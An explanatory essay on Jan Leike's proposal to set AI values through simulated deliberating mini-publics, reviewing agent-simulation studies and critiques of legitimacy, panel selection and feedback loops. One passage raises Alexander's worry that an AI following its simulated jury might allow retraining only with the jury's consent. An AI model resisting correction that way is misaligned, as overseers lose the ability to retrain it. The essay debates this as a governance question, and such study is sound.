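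They argued that a representative does not need to reproduce a person's words, as long as the group ends up with a statement its members would find equally acceptable. This is close to Leike's preferred measure. The final statements scored clearly worse when models that had not been fine-tuned wrote the criticisms for the whole group, but fine-tuned models led to statements that scored about as well as those based on real criticisms. A participant's earlier opinions and criticisms helped the model much more than demographic traits did. That supports Leike's decision not to rely on such traits, although it also suggests that asking people to judge a few sample questions might be more useful than asking for their life story.

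There are two reasons for caution. Another model, rather than the participants, estimated how acceptable each statement would be. The fine-tuned model also started with each person's opinion on the question under discussion, which makes it much easier to predict how that person will criticise a draft. Jarrett and colleagues recommend such representatives for trying out decision procedures, not for taking over decisions from people.

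*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the training Leike had in mind, because its participants talked to each other. The researchers recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four discussing 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each participant privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), chatted for four minutes with each of the other three, and then rated it again. The researchers fine-tuned three small models to predict what a given participant would write next, then let groups of agents hold the conversations themselves.

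Within human groups, private opinions moved slightly closer together, with their standard deviation (a measure of spread) falling by 0.10 on average. In groups of agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models, it fell by 0.34 without fine-tuning and by 0.06 with it. One participant thoroughly distrusted the mainstream news throughout. The agent playing this person without fine-tuning said it had changed its mind and ended at the opposite extreme, while the fine-tuned agent stayed close to the participant's opinion.

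Fine-tuning also helped on topics missing from the training data, which matters because Leike's simulation would constantly face new questions. People in these discussions rarely changed their opinions much, so a model could come close to matching them just by learning to keep its opinion nearly fixed. But the fine-tuned agents still tended to move towards the opinion of the person they were talking to, by an amount closer to how far people moved.

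Chuang and colleagues found that untrained agents responded too strongly to their partners, which seems to contradict the Korean finding that partners hardly mattered. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also reports that agents' susceptibility to the group's opinions averaged over 80%. The different models and discussion formats may explain part of the conflict. Agents may also drift towards the middle on their own. Because agents with extreme opinions usually meet partners closer to the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. A monologue control on the American discussions would help to distinguish drift from persuasion.

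Even after fine-tuning, errors grew when the agents had to respond to each other instead of continuing a real conversation. The remaining mismatch was largest in private opinions, which a vote at the end of a simulated deliberation would count. Each agent also started with the real participant's rating of the topic and the reasons for it, much as the models in the DeepMind study started with each person's opinion. Neither study tested whether a fine-tuned model can infer someone's opinion on a question nobody has asked them, which a simulated mini-public would have to do before its discussion could begin.

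## Would decisions made this way be legitimate?

Even if developers solved these problems, and a simulated mini-public nearly always reached the decision a real one would have, people might still have no good reason to accept its decisions. A legitimate decision is one that people have reason to go along with even when they disagree with it. Voters who lose a fair election have such a reason, because they had the same say as everyone else and will get another chance.

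Little academic work mentions Leike's post. Jarrett and colleagues cite it, but they studied how well models can represent people, not whether they should. Most scholarly criticism is about related systems or the use of AI in democracy generally. Objections to the post itself come mainly from Leike himself, Scott Alexander and an anonymous forum thread.

### Leike's own assessment

Leike judged the proposal against his own list of criteria for a good process:

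| Criterion | Leike's assessment |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Good: the simulation can include almost any perspective |
| Transparency | Good: anyone can read the discussions, unless they involve private information |
| Adaptability | Good: the developer can make new recordings and retrain the model |
| Practicality | Good: the models of 2023 could already support a prototype |
| Simplicity | Fair: a small, well-staffed team could build it |
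| Fairness | Depends on the choice of backgrounds and the aggregation rule |
| Incentives | Depend on who builds it |
| Representation | Poor if it requires taking part, possibly good otherwise |
| Legitimacy | Poor: most people neither take part nor understand the technology |

Representation is poor because the people in the recordings influence the outcome far more than anyone else does. Leike replies that the process could still represent the others if it reaches the decision it would have reached if they had taken part. Anyone could write a description of their own background, add themselves to the simulation and see whether the result changes. But one extra participant rarely changes the decision, so this check would reassure almost everyone, including members of a group that the simulation had left out entirely.

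Real mini-publics leave out nearly everyone too. Leike thinks they appeal to outsiders because anyone could have been selected and because people like them take part. A simulation might contain more people like them, but nobody could be selected for it. In *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished a body that resembles the people from one that they have authorised to act for them and can hold to account. A simulated mini-public could only resemble them. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a blog post that draws on Pitkin's book, suggests that democracy by random selection and deliberation appeals both to sincere engineers and to people with more self-interested motives. Its author calls this highly speculative.

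The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a trade-off between small groups, which deliberate well, and referendums or consultations, which reach many people but in less depth. Leike's simulation would greatly increase the number of decisions that get a careful discussion without increasing the number of people who take part in one.

Leike asks whether he would agree to the process without knowing what his position in society would be, a test that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. He says his answer depends on the alternative. He considers it a warning sign that the process uses technology to fix a social problem that technology caused, and he expects people without technical knowledge to be sceptical. But they could inspect the process, which is more than most technology companies offer, and might come to trust it if it built up a good record.

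That is a reasonable answer when the alternative is a few employees deciding in private. It may not persuade everybody, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation in deliberation. If those groups also refused to take part in the recordings, the model would have little to learn their views from. The OpenAI grant teams found that human decision steps helped trust, which suggests that a final human vote would do more for trust than a good record would.

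### Blame and bad decisions

If a simulated mini-public makes a bad decision, anyone can read the discussion and look for the mistake. But Leike points out that there is nobody to blame, because no person made the decision. The developer can only debug the system, update the training data or change the settings.

The best reply is that a developer remains responsible for what its product does, however it arrives at the product's rules, just as a company that hires a contractor to make decisions still has to answer for them. This reply works only if the developer cannot excuse itself by saying that the public decided. The simulation would make that excuse tempting, because the transcript would show citizens arguing and voting, even though the developer had chosen the citizens, their briefing and the voting rule.

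Leike also warns that a democratic process can produce silly results. His example is Boaty McBoatface, the winning entry in a 2016 online poll to name a British research ship. Officials gave the ship another name. A simulated mini-public seems less likely to vote for a joke, because its members deliberate first and imitate people whom the developer paid to take the question seriously. Somebody would still need the power to overrule it, and the more often they did so, the less it would restrain them.

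Existing inequality is harder to correct, and Leike considers it the biggest risk in combining people's preferences. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are recorded discussing how a chatbot should advise people about rent disputes. The tenant may accept a poor compromise out of habit or fear of eviction. A model that learns from the recording will imitate this caution, even though a simulated tenant faces no risk of eviction. The developer could compensate by choosing different backgrounds for the simulated participants or a different aggregation rule, but it would first have to decide what distribution of power is fair, which is itself a value question.

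### Choosing the jury

Alexander's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* treats the proposal as one answer to what powerful AI systems should ultimately obey. Others include the company that built them, the government, a document such as the Model Spec, and the AI's own understanding of morality. Alexander likes the simulated jury because it is fair, at least in theory, and gives no organisation unlimited power. He also thinks it is less likely to go badly wrong than asking an AI to work out the moral law directly.

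Alexander's main fear is that the proposal would bind the entire future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025. Leike plans to retrain the model on new recordings, but Alexander doubts that this solves the problem. An AI that does what its simulated jury wants may allow the retraining only if the jury agrees, and people who are sure of their opinions might not want their successors to overrule them.

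Leike doesn't give the simulation that much authority, and he lets the developer decide when to retrain the model. This prevents the jury from entrenching itself, but it also removes the check on power that Alexander values, because a company could retrain the model whenever it disliked the answers. Both dangers would be smaller if an independent body chose the participants and set the dates for new recordings in advance, but people would need a reason to trust that body.

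Alexander also worries that companies would pick the jury to get the answers they want. If the jury decided that AI should not respect trans people's pronouns, for example, he doubts that companies would go along with it. He is not sure that hand-picking would be wrong, since a debate among great poets, moral philosophers and saints might be more interesting than one between a plumber and a barista. But people would then have to accept the panel's decisions because its members are wise rather than because they represent the public.

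A company could also get the answer it wants without hand-picking panel members. Suppose 60% of the population favours one side of a question. If twelve people drawn at random vote according to their existing views, there is about a 16% chance that a majority will favour the other side. A company that secretly draws ten such panels has about an 82% chance of getting at least one that favours the minority view, and can publish only that one. Ten real mini-publics at $200,000 each would cost $2 million and involve 120 potential witnesses. Simulating them would be cheap and easy to hide.

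Leike's safeguard is openness, since users could rerun the deliberation with different members or a different voting rule. This would expose an unusual panel if outsiders can run the same model with enough different backgrounds. A public lottery that fixed the panel before the developer saw any results would make it harder for the developer to choose a panel that gives the result it wants.

### Present values or better ones

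Leike subtitled his proposal "building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Leike considers his proposal a concrete step in that direction because it would teach AI systems how people think about value questions.

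But Leike also wants the simulation to represent the values people have now. To reach extrapolated volition, the simulated people would have to keep revising their views and so make moral progress themselves. In his scheme, real people have to change their minds first, and the developer then records them again. He lists the slow pace of this progress as a disadvantage.

For example, a faithful simulation of the British public in 1950 would probably have supported the criminal laws against homosexuality until new recordings captured a change in opinion. If a developer had instead let the simulated people develop their views for a few decades, those views might have anticipated the change or moved in some other direction. Nobody in 1950 could have told which had happened, because a developer can check simulated present values against a real mini-public but can't convene one of wiser people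 from the future.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a developer makes the participants smarter, because this may also change their values, as Leike recognises. A religious nurse might accept being outvoted by her neighbours, but she has less reason to accept a vote cast in her name by a better-read version of herself that no longer shares her faith.

Some evidence suggests that people would welcome a process that improves on their present values. The forum post *Aligned with who* describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author presented in March 2023. They concluded that respondents may be open to aligning AI with procedures for arriving at better values, and that the current default for choosing an AI's values would lead to the outcome respondents liked least. However, it is easier to approve of such a procedure in a survey than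 to accept its decision on abortion.

Wiser people might also go on disagreeing. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says that extrapolated volition does not require everyone to agree on everything, so the choice of aggregation rule would still matter. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a hidden common goal for AI to discover. On this view, people have the particular moralities of their own cultures. That supports Leike's choice to imitate actual people, but it makes a single set of defaults for the whole world harder to justify.

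### What people lose by not taking part

Some philosophers object to automating democracy even when the automation works well. They argue that language models should not take over the parts of the democratic process that are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they lead to. They also argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to settle their conflicts, and that models should not displace these procedures. They would rather use models to support informal public debate, in which people get information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

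On this view, cancelling an election would wrong the voters even if a pollster could predict the result perfectly, because voting is how they exercise an equal share of power. The government would know from the prediction what voters want, but the voters would have no control over the government.

Leike defends his proposal as a way to approximate democratic institutions, not replace them. This defence works well for questions that a company's staff now answer by themselves. No citizen loses a vote when a simulation, instead of an employee, decides how a chatbot should respond to a request for a racist joke. But a simulated mini-public reproduces only the decision a real one would make. If a real mini-public's authority comes partly from citizens deciding together, even a perfectly accurate simulation lacks that part of the authority.

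As the simulation improved, it would also become harder to keep it from replacing the mini-publics it is meant to approximate. An agency that could get a reliable answer almost at once would struggle to justify the time and expense of a real mini-public. Leike warns against relying too heavily on the simulation for important decisions, but a warning is unlikely to deter agencies when the simulation saves so much time and money.

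Audrey Tang (2025), Taiwan's first digital minister, compared automated deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The robots may lift a lot, but our "civic muscle" will waste away. Tang, speaking to social entrepreneurs on 30 October 2025, was criticizing an idea heard from policymakers, in which chatbots interview people for a few minutes and then debate each other to produce a policy. Tang was not talking about Leike's post.

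Tang called this a "Habermas machine", but in DeepMind's system of that name, people write the opinions and criticisms. Tang's description is closer to Leike's last step, in which models generate the whole discussion.

A week later, in *Communal AI for a Plural World* (2025), Tang accepted that automated deliberation can produce fairly good policies, but said that people's capacity to listen, deliberate and care for each other is "the real target" and the policies are almost a by-product. More accurate simulation therefore does not answer the objection. Tang (2026) extended the gym comparison to any blind delegation of work to an opaque AI system, adding that people also go to the gym to make friends.

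Tang would rather use AI to help people deliberate. In March 2024, 447 Taiwanese citizens, selected to match the population, met online in groups of about ten to discuss fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. A language model combined the groups' proposals in an afternoon, which Tang says would have taken human facilitators a week. More than 85% of participants supported the resulting package, and Taiwan's parliament had passed the necessary laws by July.

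This is good evidence that a mini-public can be much faster than Leike assumed, but weaker evidence for the civic benefits Tang cares about most. Tang credits more than 100 such meetings with raising trust in Taiwan's presidency from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020, though in that period Taiwan also changed presidents and handled the pandemic unusually well.

Leike could reply that nobody would otherwise hold these deliberations, because no public could work through a million small questions about chatbot answers. He could add that the deliberations he proposes to record would give some people practice they would not otherwise get. The gym comparison is most convincing for the larger questions, which people would have deliberated on themselves if the simulation had not been available.

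### Importing values that AI has shaped

A commenter in the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 13, 2023* argued, under the heading "Who is training who?", that Leike would end up exporting values to society under the illusion of importing them. People get their values partly from stories, textbooks, films and news. AI systems will increasingly write these, and the people who align the systems will influence the content. A developer that later records the public's values to train a model may therefore be collecting opinions that its own products helped to form.

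Retraining, Leike's protection against outdated values, could strengthen this loop. Suppose 52% of a mini-public prefers one way of answering a question. Under majority rule, the chatbot will answer everyone that way. If hearing the answer repeatedly persuades a few more people, the next recordings might show 55% in favour, and the developer would take this as confirming the earlier decision.

The commenter's argument would also disqualify elections and real mini-publics, though, because it dismisses the values people hold on the assumption that a small elite has always shaped them through religion, art and culture. Another commenter replied that somebody has to propose a method and start testing it soon, because the likely alternative is a mixture of lobbying and saying what sounds acceptable, which would produce worse results than existing democratic institutions do.

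One company could both influence millions of people's opinions and run the process that measures them, which would be new. Old recordings would help outsiders watch for this. They could put the same question to models trained on recordings from different years, see which answers had changed, and check whether opinion had moved further among heavy users of the company's chatbot than among people who never use it.
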